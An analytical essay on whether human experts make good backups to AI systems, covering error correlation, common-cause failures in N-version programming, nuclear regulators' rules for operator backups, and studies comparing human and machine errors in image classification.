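# Human experts as backups to AI systems: do people and machines fail on different cases, and will they continue to?

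## Why a backup must fail on different cases

A backup is a second means of doing a job in case the first one fails. Hospitals have generators, airliners have two pilots, and organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for serious decisions often keep a human expert in reserve, such as a radiologist who reads a scan after software has analysed it or an engineer who reviews code that a model wrote. The usual justification is that people and machines make different mistakes, so one will catch what the other misses. This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds may vary from job to job and change as people work with AI and learn from it. Some simple arithmetic shows why it matters that their mistakes differ.

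A writer runs a letter through a spelling checker and then gives it to a friend to read. The checker and the friend are two channels. A channel is one source of judgement (a person, a group or an AI system) in an arrangement that has several. Redundancy means having more than one channel for the same task, so that one can catch what another misses. The friend catches "form" where the writer meant "from", which the checker misses because both are words, and the checker catches "recieve", which the friend misses while reading quickly for the sense. But if the letter also gives the wrong date for a party, both miss the error because neither has the right date to compare it with. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several channels fail at once for one shared reason. Adding a third reader who doesn't know the date wouldn't help.

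The checker and the friend show complementarity if they do better together than either would alone. Their oracle accuracy is the share of words on which at least one of them is right, which is the accuracy they would reach if somebody always picked the right answer whenever either gave it. Real pairs tend to fall short of this ceiling because somebody has to decide which to believe, as the writer does when the checker underlines an unusual surname and the friend says to leave it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses an oracle of this kind to measure the most a human and an AI could gain from each other. It also explains that accuracy figures alone cannot show how large this gain could be, because two equally accurate sources that fail on almost the same items have almost nothing to offer each other.

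### How often both miss the same case

Suppose one channel misses a share p1 of the dangerous cases and the other misses a share p2. If the misses are statistically independent, both channels miss a share p1·p2 of the cases. Usually the misses are related, and the error correlation, written φ (phi), measures how strongly. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no variables, whether the first channel got a case wrong and whether the second did. φ is zero when the errors are independent, positive when they coincide more often than they would by chance, and negative when they coincide less often.

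To get from φ to the rate of joint failure, start with the product and add the covariance of the two errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of software that AI systems write, defend and test, sets the problem out in this form, and Shi and colleagues call the added term "excess joint error". The covariance is φ times the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no error with rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Hence:

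both miss = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

If a human expert who misses 20% of dangerous cases backs up an AI that misses 5%, the product of their miss rates is 1.0% and the square-root term is about 0.087. The comparison is a second AI that also misses 5% and whose errors have a φ of 0.6 with those of the first.

| Backup to an AI that misses 5% | φ | Both miss | Share of the AI's misses that the backup catches |
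|---|---|---|---|
| Human who misses 20% | 0 | 1.0% | 80% |
| Human who misses 20% | 0.1 | 1.9% | 63% |
| Human who misses 20% | 0.3 | 3.6% | 28% |
| Second AI that misses 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |

The expert makes four times as many mistakes as the second AI but can still be the better backup, though only if φ stays below about 0.24. At about 0.46, the highest φ these two error rates allow, the expert misses every case the AI misses and is useless as a backup.

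The φ of 0.6 is realistic for two machines. Shi and colleagues found a φ of 0.60 between two language models and 0.41 between human raters and a model, on tasks where people and models were each wrong on roughly a third of the items. The 0.41 should not go straight into the table, because the range φ can take depends on the error rates. But when two candidate backups are equally accurate, the one with the lower φ is the better choice, whatever the exact values.

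In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues for redundancy with the roles reversed, so that the AI backs up a laboratory worker. In Radpour's table, a worker who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 60% together miss 8%. That figure is the product of their miss rates, 20% and 40%, and leaves out φ. If φ were 0.3, the pair would miss about 14%, and adding the AI would cut the worker's miss rate by six percentage points instead of twelve. Radpour gives reasons to expect a low correlation but does not measure it.

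All these figures assume that either channel can raise the alarm alone. If both had to agree before anyone acted, adding the expert would do harm, because the pair would miss every case that either of them misses, which is 24% of the dangerous cases at φ = 0. Letting either one raise the alarm leads to more false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, the AI gives a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones, the expert does so on 5%, and all errors are independent. The AI alone misses five dangerous cases and raises 198 false alarms, while the pair misses one and raises 683. The pair therefore catches four more dangerous cases, with about 120 extra false alarms for each. Radpour treats a false alarm as friction and a missed hazard as catastrophe, which seems right where an alarm means checking a fume cupboard again, but much less obviously right where it means a biopsy.

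### Why the errors might differ, and why they might not

People and machines reach their judgements in different ways. Ghanem points to differences in how they learn, in their data and in their objectives, and offers some evidence from images: small alterations that reliably fool image classifiers, and that carry over from one model to another, sway people only when they have very little time to look, and even then far less than they sway the classifiers. Radpour adds that a language model does not tire in the evening or come to accept a bad practice because months have passed without an accident. People and machines can also have different information. A physician in the room can see that a patient is grey and sweating, while a model that reads the notes has only what somebody typed. Their aims can differ too. A model may have learned to predict which scans earlier doctors marked as abnormal,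 while the doctor in front of the patient has to decide what to do next.

AI systems learn much of what they know from people, and a model that learns from human labels picks up the labellers' mistakes along with their knowledge. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an example in which the aid is right whenever its user would have been right, and in some other cases too. The user's chance of a correct decision with the aid is 67%, compared with 68% in the same example without that dependence between aid and user. The difference is very small, but it counts against the once popular idea of building decision aids to imitate experts.

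People and machines can also fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. Software engineers found this when separate teams wrote the same program in the hope that a bug in one version would not appear in the others. As Ghanem recounts, Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that such versions will fail together whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams have no contact. Knight and Leveson then found the effect in 27 independently written programs. In the earlier example, the AI misses 5% of dangerous cases and the expert misses 20%. If one dangerous case in ten is hard, those rates could arise from the AI missing 1% of the easy cases and 41% of the hard ones, while the expert misses 15% and 65%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 2.8% of all dangerous cases, nearly three times the 1.0% that the overall rates would suggest. Difficulty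 alone therefore produces a φ of 0.21, most of the way to 0.24.

Both channels may also receive the same faulty input, as with the wrong date in the letter. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes how, in the North American blackout of 2003, backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were too similar. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates the problem with three AI reviewers who vote on unsafe tasks, with the majority deciding. The vote was wrong on 0.4% of tasks without a shared fault, and on 99.6% when all three reviewers received the same faulty observation. A faulty observation misled each simulated reviewer more than 90% of the time, so a majority vote could hardly have helped. A human who looked at the same screen and had no other way to check it would not help either.

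A backup can still be useful when φ is positive. At 0.3, the expert in the table catches more than a quarter of what the AI misses. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example in which human and algorithm both do worse on the same kind of case, yet the combination beats each of them. This requires the gap between their performance to vary a good deal from case to case, and the combination to give more weight to whichever is better on the case at hand.

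### Four positions on human backups

People who agree that a backup must fail on different cases still disagree about whether it should be a human expert. Some would keep human experts even where the machine is more accurate, because people make different mistakes. The evidence best supports combining human and AI judgements while keeping the human judgement separate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking AI outputs, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI ratings according to how confident the AI rater was, and the result was better than either set alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found relatively few items on which people could correct the AI, but they consider human judgement hardest to replace on those items. Ghanem makes a narrower case for keeping people. Different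 AI models can also back each other up, and deterministic tools can do so for the faults they cover, so independence alone doesn't prove that the backup must be a person. On this view, people are still needed to decide what a system ought to do, to answer for it and to stop it from outside, since an attacker who has corrupted a model has corrupted every check that runs on it.

A more pessimistic view is that humans are becoming too inaccurate to help. Shi and colleagues describe the human at the end of the oversight chain as "fast becoming the weak link", because AI outputs grow longer and more complex with every generation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a formal argument for this view, based on correlation neglect. It models a person who combines her own evidence with an AI's and treats the two as independent when they partly rest on the same facts. In the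 model, τ0 is the strength of what everyone knows beforehand, τH is the strength of the person's own evidence, τA is the strength of the AI's, T is the sum of the three, and λ is the overlap. The expected loss is 1/(τ0 + τA) for the AI alone and 1/T + 2λτA/T² for the person with the AI. If all three strengths are 1 and the overlap is 0.25, the expected loss is 0.50 for either alone and 0.39 for the person with AI help. If the AI's evidence is instead four times as strong, the expected loss is 0.20 for the AI alone and 0.22 for the person with its help, so her involvement makes the result worse.

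When the person and the AI share more of their evidence, she can do worse with the AI than without it, because she counts the shared evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows that a more capable AI can also make her do worse than she would alone. Applied to data on people answering questions with chatbots, Bennouna's model places GPT-4o, now an old system, in the region where the AI does better alone, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b at the edge of the region where the combination does better.

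This can happen even when the person does not misjudge the overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a rational decision maker who is merely unsure how good the AI is. If the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers, and its predictions carry some minimum of information, she can find a rule for using it that is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, such a rule exists only when the AI is good enough, or she is bad enough, to outweigh the correlation. In forecasting and social science data, the human and model errors were positively correlated. Prompts that told the model to look for what others might have missed lowered the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder read this as a drift towards automation. Their analysis applies most directly to people who blend an AI's advice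 into their own judgement, and less to an expert who judges separately and can raise an alarm alone.

Another group worries less about accuracy than that people who learn from AI may come to make the same mistakes it does, which would make them less useful as backups. Ghanem writes that a person's independence from a machine "erodes with exposure" unless the working arrangements protect it. One form of this is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's wrong advice while it is being given. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups of raters without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong, while groups who saw candidate answers from that model were right on 20.6%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with and without the model's answers. The records do not show that raters were assigned at random, so the comparison is suggestive. The more troubling form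 is bias transmission, in which people continue to make a machine's systematic error after they stop receiving its advice.

The formula shows why shared failures are a greater concern than lost skill. If the expert in the example gets rustier and misses 30% of dangerous cases instead of 20%, with φ still at zero, the pair misses 1.5% of them. If she instead studies with the AI and lowers her miss rate to 15%, but φ rises to 0.3, the pair misses 3.1%. Her unaided performance, meaning how well she does with no AI available at that moment, has improved, but she is a much worse backup than she was, and a test of her accuracy would not detect this.

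Learning from AI may make people better at checking claims. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a preprint, proposes how. In this theory, people who judge a claim with an assistant's help, and afterwards get a correct explanation from another source, learn mainly from the checks they make themselves. They check more when the assistant seems fallible, so practice with an assistant known to err should leave them better at judging alone, months later, than practice with one that is always right. Trattner has simulated this but not yet tested it in an experiment. The theory also implies a problem, because people's confidence in an assistant grows with every correct verdict. Suppose people hear that an assistant is right 80% of the time and give that statement the weight of ten observed verdicts. After twenty correct verdicts in a row, they will put its reliability at 93% and check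 less.

Trattner does not claim that people always benefit. He describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse without it than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. What people learn from probably matters more than how much they use AI. Correct explanations from an independent source can teach a person to find the machine's mistakes, but a person whose only feedback comes from the machine is taught those mistakes too. The theory predicts accuracy, but makes no direct prediction about φ.

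### Is complementarity the right thing to measure?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) criticize the concept of complementarity in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Formally, a human-AI team achieves complementarity on a set of cases if its total loss is smaller than the human's and smaller than the AI's. They raise four objections. First, no good theory explains when or why complementarity should occur. Second, nobody can compute it without the right answers, so it describes past cases and cannot help a doctor decide whom to believe about the patient now waiting. Third, it is relative, so a human and an AI that both perform very badly can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together. Fourth, it is a yes-or-no property, so a tiny gain satisfies it as fully as a large one, however much time and effort the gain took. Complementarity is also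 hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which human-AI teams on average did no better than the better of their two members.

They reply by keeping the measure but claiming less for it. They borrow from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. On this view, a record of complementarity is evidence that a particular way of working together is such a process, and a patient can reasonably give it weight without knowing whether it will hold in her own case. Other evidence includes proper validation, competent users and monitoring after every software update. A process can also be reliable without complementarity. If an AI never erred on some task, no team could beat it, but a person who deferred to it would still be part of a reliable process.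 They suggest subtracting the cost of the interaction from the gain, with each institution stating and defending how it weighs one against the other.

This seems a fair answer to the objection that the measure uses only past results, since most evidence of reliability does too. It is a weaker answer to the question of how long a record stays valid, because a new version of the model, or a few years of experts learning from it, can change φ without anyone noticing. For backups, the choice of loss is a further problem. In the example with 10,000 cases, the AI alone made 203 errors, the expert alone would have made 515, and the pair made 684. If all errors count equally, the pair fails the test for complementarity badly, even though it cut the missed dangers from five to one.

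## Nuclear control rooms: operators as the backup to software

Nuclear power plants have automatic systems that shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling when something goes wrong. As plants replace analog equipment with digital systems, a single software error could disable every copy of a safety system at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's plants, therefore asks what would still work if that happened. One backup it accepts, under certain conditions, is an operator in the control room. Concern about shared failures predates digital equipment. In 1969 the NRC's predecessor was already asking reactor makers to search their designs for failures that could affect several safeguards at once.

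### Identical computers and separately written programs

Two identical pumps protect a plant fairly well because they usually wear out at different times. Two identical computers give similar protection against a burnt-out chip, but none against a mistake in their shared program, because the same program with the same inputs will go wrong in both. The Ariane 5 rocket had two inertial reference units, which tracked its motion and orientation, with identical hardware and software. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes how a number in the active unit grew too large for the program to handle, and the unit shut itself down, as its designers intended. The backup unit had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket could not survive with both units off.

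Ashmore and colleagues also describe an Airbus A330 that landed at Taipei in 2020. All three of its primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, and the aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had no other failure of this kind in more than 8.7 million flights, so there was no reason in its record to expect this one. The pilots could act as a backup because their manual brakes still worked.

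An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which programs written by separate teams vote on each answer. It can provide very high reliability only if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the classic test of that assumption, the experiment with 27 programs mentioned earlier. Students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, which the experimenters had revised after an earlier project ran into ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if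 it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

Individually, six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. Shared teachers cannot explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot one of the two ways the points can be arranged. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest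 is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They said that the students had worked casually, that 200 tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and that identical faults were rare in their own study of six programs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of cases on average, a lower rate than any the critics had published, and that the students had done their own testing before the 200-case screen. They also pointed out that the six-program study had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input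 and so cause a vote to go wrong.

Their best reply is that other researchers confirmed the result. A NASA-led group tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports this work, and both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, co-wrote it. The complaint about using students is fairer, but it also applies to the critics' experiments.

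Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment, despite the shared failures. Groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of cases, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement compared with seventeenfold in the original experiment. One task is not enough to conclude that AI systems write less varied programs than students do, because a few bad programs can dominate these averages. Ron and colleagues also trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had thought the specification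 clear.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results for machines in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

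### What a plant must show

If separate authorship is not enough, a regulator has to decide how different a backup must be. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a 2010 technical report, sorts backups mainly by technology. An analog backup differs most from a digital system. Two kinds of digital device, such as a general-purpose microprocessor and a chip with circuits configured for one task, differ less, and two makes of microprocessor differ least. The report also offers a way to score a design's diversity, but the NRC now warns that this method has not been benchmarked and should not be a plant's only justification that its design is diverse enough.

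The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), now in its ninth revision, sets out how the agency's staff should review a company's plans for a digital system. They first consider how much depends on the system. The system that shuts down the reactor needs a full analysis, while a chiller that cools the control room needs a less rigorous one because plant staff can control the temperature in other ways and shut down the plant if necessary.

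For the most important systems, the company must then assume, for every event in the plant's safety analysis, that a hidden design defect disables all the redundant parts at once, just as the event occurs. It must also consider a defect that makes the system act when it should not, for instance by starting equipment that isn't needed. In that case the company need not assume another accident at the same time, because the false action itself starts the problem. The NRC considers all these failures unlikely enough that the company may analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones.

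The company cannot avoid this exercise just by claiming that a shared failure is very improbable. In its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the NRC says that experience with digital systems is still too limited to give confidence in such probabilities. Drawing on NASA's work, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical software needs. A company may still use a risk calculation, but the simplest accepted version assumes that the shared failure is certain to happen. The failure then counts as insignificant only if it adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage and less than one in ten million to the yearly chance of a large early release of radioactivity.

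If a shared failure remains significant, the company can try to rule it out by showing that the system contains sufficiently different parts that share no power supply, memory or maintenance tools whose failure could disable them all. It can also test every possible combination and sequence of inputs, though this is practical only for a very simple device, or show that the plant would stay within its safety limits despite the failure. Otherwise it generally needs what the NRC calls a diverse means, which may be an existing system, a new one or an action by an operator. This backup can do a different job from the failed system if it still controls the accident, and it need not meet the full standards for safety equipment if it is good enough for the purpose. But the company must document why the same defect is unlikely to disable the backup too.

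### When an operator counts

Operators count as a backup only if they can act soon enough to control the accident. The NRC sets no fixed number of minutes, because the time available depends on the accident, but the company must show through a study of human performance that the action is feasible and reliable. In comments on a 2020 draft, Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that the wording gave operators time to realise they had to act but not to carry out the action, and asked for a margin between the time available and the time the whole task takes. Misleading displays can use up that margin. The NRC gives the example of a defect that lets only part of the emergency cooling start while the display indicates success, which may take an operator longer to sort out than a complete failure to start.

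The operator also needs instruments and controls that the defect is unlikely to affect. A manual control should connect downstream of the equipment that may fail, so that the operator's command bypasses that equipment. The main control room must normally have such displays and controls for the plant's most important safety functions, which in today's reactors include controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and keeping the containment sealed. Approved procedures must prescribe the manual actions, and operators must be trained in them. A company may propose another arrangement if it keeps the plant as safe.

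Nuclear Automation Engineering complained that the draft seemed to require electrically separate equipment for these displays, which the company considered an unnecessary expense. It argued that the displays only had to be independent enough that one design defect would not disable both the main system and its backup. The 2024 version explains "independent and diverse" as meaning unlikely to suffer the same common-cause failure, and it doesn't require the displays to be hardwired. This seems the right test, because separate cables would not help if both screens ran the same faulty program.

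The NRC's treatment of alarms covers a case where people depend on the system they are supposed to back up. Suppose a company replaces a plant's analog control room alarms with digital ones, and a defect silences them. Every automatic protection may still work, but the operators may fail to take an action the plant needs because no alarm alerts them. The NRC lets the company assume in its analysis that the operators will certainly fail. To assume a lower chance of failure, the company has to justify the figure, for example by pointing to other instruments that would show the operators what is happening. An operator who reads only the failed system's screens is therefore not an independent backup, however well trained, because the defect affects what the operator sees.

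### From operators to experts who check AI

The same problem can arise wherever an expert checks an AI system. If an AI's summary of a patient's records leaves out an allergy, a doctor who reads only the summary has no way to notice, much like an operator with a faulty display. The rule about controls also applies. If an engineer can stop an AI agent only by sending it a message, the control runs through the system that may have failed. Cutting off the agent's network access avoids this problem. An expert may also have enough time to read an answer but not enough to check it and respond to any error.

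Other parts of the nuclear arrangement are much harder to copy. The company analyses a list of accidents in advance, and the operators check quantities such as pressure and temperature against safe limits that engineers have worked out. They follow a written procedure, and when they are unsure, shutting down the reactor is often safe. The company can rehearse these responses and measure how often the operators succeed. An expert judging an AI's legal argument or treatment plan may have no instrument that shows whether it is right and no procedure that covers it. Rejecting the AI's answer is not always safe either, since a patient may need the treatment.

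The NRC can also concentrate on the operator's equipment because it asks the operator for only fairly narrow judgements. If a reliable gauge shows that pressure has passed a limit, and the procedure gives the next step, it matters little whether the operator reasons like the people who wrote the software. Such similarity matters far more when an expert has to work out the answer herself. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made the same mistakes in the hard parts of the problem, so an expert with full access to the original evidence may also go wrong where the AI does.

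Whether a system and its backup fail independently is easier to establish for AI than for reactors. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that the NRC has to judge independence largely from the design of the equipment. People and AI systems often make enough errors that researchers can give both the same cases and count how often they fail together.

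## Image classification: when a person adds more than a second machine

Image recognition suits this kind of counting because every picture has a known right answer and one person can label a couple of hundred in one sitting. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) uses it to compare three kinds of pair: two people, two machines, or one of each. The comparison matters to anyone who already relies on one person or machine and can afford to add another.

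The researchers took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as chairs, bears and boats, and distorted each one at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. Then 145 people each sorted 200 images into the categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, so at least six people judged each image. Five neural networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161) classified the same images. These were well-known designs of the 2010s, and far stronger systems have since replaced them. The researchers retrained copies of each network on noisy images for different lengths of time, so some were worse than people at the task and some were better.

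The participants never saw a network's answers. A statistical model combined each pair's judgements afterwards, having learned from other images how accurate people and networks were and how well their confidence predicted their accuracy. The results therefore show how much two judgements can achieve when they are combined well. They don't show how well a person would decide whether to believe a machine.

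People and networks found different images hard. On some, at least four of the five networks were right, while at most one of six people was, and all six said they were unsure. On others, all six people were right and highly confident, while at most one network was right.

### How independent the pairs were

The model assumes that each channel has a hidden score for every category and usually picks the category with the highest score. Its correlation, ρ, measures how closely two channels' scores rise and fall together. When ρ is high and one channel's score for "bear" is unusually high on an image, the other's tends to be high too. At the lowest noise level, ρ was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks.

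These numbers measure how strongly the two channels' scores are correlated, whereas φ measures only whether the channels are wrong on the same cases. Two good channels can have correlated scores and still seldom be wrong together, because both usually score the right category well above the others. The 0.4 therefore cannot be used in the earlier formula for joint failures, but it is reasonable evidence that a person and a network are more independent of each other than two people or two networks are.

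Pairs of one person and one network were generally more accurate than pairs of two people or two networks, especially on the noisiest images. Adding a network to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the network was the less accurate of the two. Similarly, adding a person to a network could help more than adding a second network, even when that network was more accurate than the person. AlexNet was a partial exception, because it was so much less accurate than the other networks that a person paired with it did not always beat two people.

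### The strength of a pair

Steyvers and colleagues also derive a formula for when a mixed pair should win. They call this complementarity, but their test is stricter than the usual one, because the mixed pair has to beat both two people and two machines. In the formula, a is a channel's ability to discriminate, meaning how far its average score for the right category stands above its scores for the wrong ones, and σ is how much its scores vary from image to image. A pair's accuracy depends only on its strength, r, and the number of categories. For two equally able channels of the same kind:

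r = (a/σ)·√[2/(1+ρ)]

For a person with ability aH and a machine with ability aM, whose scores vary equally:

r = (1/σ)·√[(aH² + aM² − 2aH·aM·ρ)/(1−ρ²)]

When aH and aM are the same, the second formula reduces to the first, and only the correlation matters. The table uses the correlations from the paper's predictions. These cover all the noise levels, so they differ a little from the correlations above. The last column converts strength into accuracy for 16 categories, assuming each channel alone is right on 75% of images.

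| Who judges | ρ | Strength, with one channel alone as 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | | 1.00 | 75% |
| Two machines | 0.71 | 1.08 | 80% |
| Two people | 0.62 | 1.11 | 82% |
| A person and a machine | 0.33 | 1.23 | 88% |

The second machine adds five percentage points and the person adds thirteen, although the person is no better at the task than the machine. This is the best quantitative case for a human backup in this kind of work, and it depends entirely on the human-machine correlation of 0.33. If that correlation rose to 0.62, a person and a machine together would do no better than two people.

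The mixed pair's advantage also depends on the person and the machine being about equally good. At the paper's correlations, a machine gains more from a second machine than from a person once its ability is about 1.4 times the person's. If the person is right on 75% of images, the machine reaches that point when it is right on about 94%. A person gains more from a second person than from a machine once the machine's ability falls below about 0.8 of the person's, or about 58% accuracy in the same example. Steyvers and colleagues checked their predictions against 320 comparisons, which covered every combination of noise level, amount of retraining and choice of networks, and they describe the zone in which mixed pairs win as relatively narrow. Perfect independence (ρ = 0) would make the zone much wider but would not remove its limits. Even then, the mixed pair would lose to two machines if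 the machine had more than about 2.4 times the person's ability.

### When more correlation helps

According to the same formula, higher correlation lowers a mixed pair's accuracy only while ρ is below the ratio of the weaker member's ability to the stronger member's. Above that ratio, it raises accuracy. Suppose the weaker member has 0.4 of the other's ability. The pair is then 1.04 times as strong as the stronger member alone if ρ is 0.1, equally strong if ρ is 0.4, and 1.20 times as strong if ρ is 0.8.

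A weak channel whose errors closely follow a strong one's can help remove the strong one's errors. Sound engineers do something similar with a microphone at the back of a hall. It picks up little of the singer but much of the same background noise as the microphone on stage, so they can use it to subtract that noise.

I doubt this rescues many human backups, would be the natural reaction of anyone who runs one, and the arithmetic supports it.

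The referee would have to know both abilities and the correlation precisely, and a doctor or engineer who reviews an AI's answer has none of these figures. There would also be little left to gain, because if the person is right on 75% of images, a machine with two and a half times the person's ability is right on practically all of them.

### Asking people how sure they are

Part of the mixed pairs' success came from using confidence as well as labels. With only the two chosen labels, accuracy on the noisiest images was 63.6%. Adding the people's ratings of low, medium or high confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the networks' confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, and a correction for the categories that people and networks each tended to confuse, accuracy reached 74.8%. On the clearest images, the same additions raised accuracy from 89.5% to 93.3%.

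The networks' confidence was more useful than the people's, probably because a network gave a figure for each of the 16 categories while a person gave a single rating. But the human rating takes almost no effort to collect. An organisation that records only whether its expert agrees with the AI loses useful information, because a confident objection should be treated differently from a hesitant one.

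### Do newer vision models err more like people?

The case for pairing a person with a machine would weaken if machines began to make the same mistakes as people. Many vision scientists would welcome that change because they want networks that can serve as models of human sight. Steyvers and colleagues point out that this aim conflicts with building a useful partner, but the vision scientists' measurements are still helpful.

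Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the usual measure, which they call error consistency. Two channels that are each right on 95% of images will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of them by luck alone, so raw agreement says little. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

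κ is 0 if the errors coincide no more often than by chance and 1 if they coincide completely. It equals φ when the two channels are equally accurate and is closer to zero otherwise. For the AI and the expert in the first section's example, with miss rates of 5% and 20%, a φ of 0.3 corresponds to a κ of 0.23.

The 2020 experiments compared sixteen networks with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. The networks agreed closely with each other, and two of quite different design reached a κ of 0.793 on line drawings. Better networks did not make more human-like errors on either kind of picture, though they did on silhouettes. Geirhos and his co-authors remark that combining several such networks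 may help less than one would like, which fits the high correlations between machines that Steyvers and colleagues found two years later.

A larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images and collected 85,120 judgements from 90 people. The best models beat people on most of the sets. Most models still shared their errors with other models more than with people, but in many cases those trained on ten to a thousand times as many images made errors more like people's than the others did.

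*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for the same 17 sets. ViT-22B is a very large image classifier, OpenCLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions, and Imagen is an image generator that researchers adapted to classify.

| Compared with people | κ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |
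| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |
| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring the images made OpenCLIP's errors much more like human errors, without any retraining. Wolff and colleagues attribute this to the eye, which passes on mainly coarse detail in a brief glimpse, whereas the model normally receives all the fine detail. Some of the difference between human and machine errors therefore came from the visual detail each received. Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy by six points. If the model is meant to work with a person rather than simulate one, the images should keep their fine detail.

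The severity of the distortion also matters. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regrouped the same human data by how hard each distortion was for people. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer. Several models came close to people in which wrong answers they gave, but not in which images they failed on. Under severe distortion, people's errors varied more from person to person. Convolutional networks, the type that Steyvers and colleagues used, made fairly human-like errors under mild distortion, but with heavy blur or random noise their κ with people fell almost to zero. Models trained on both pictures and text made human-like errors most consistently, but none matched the agreement between people. A person may therefore add least on slightly degraded pictures, where the same features mislead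 both the person and the machine.

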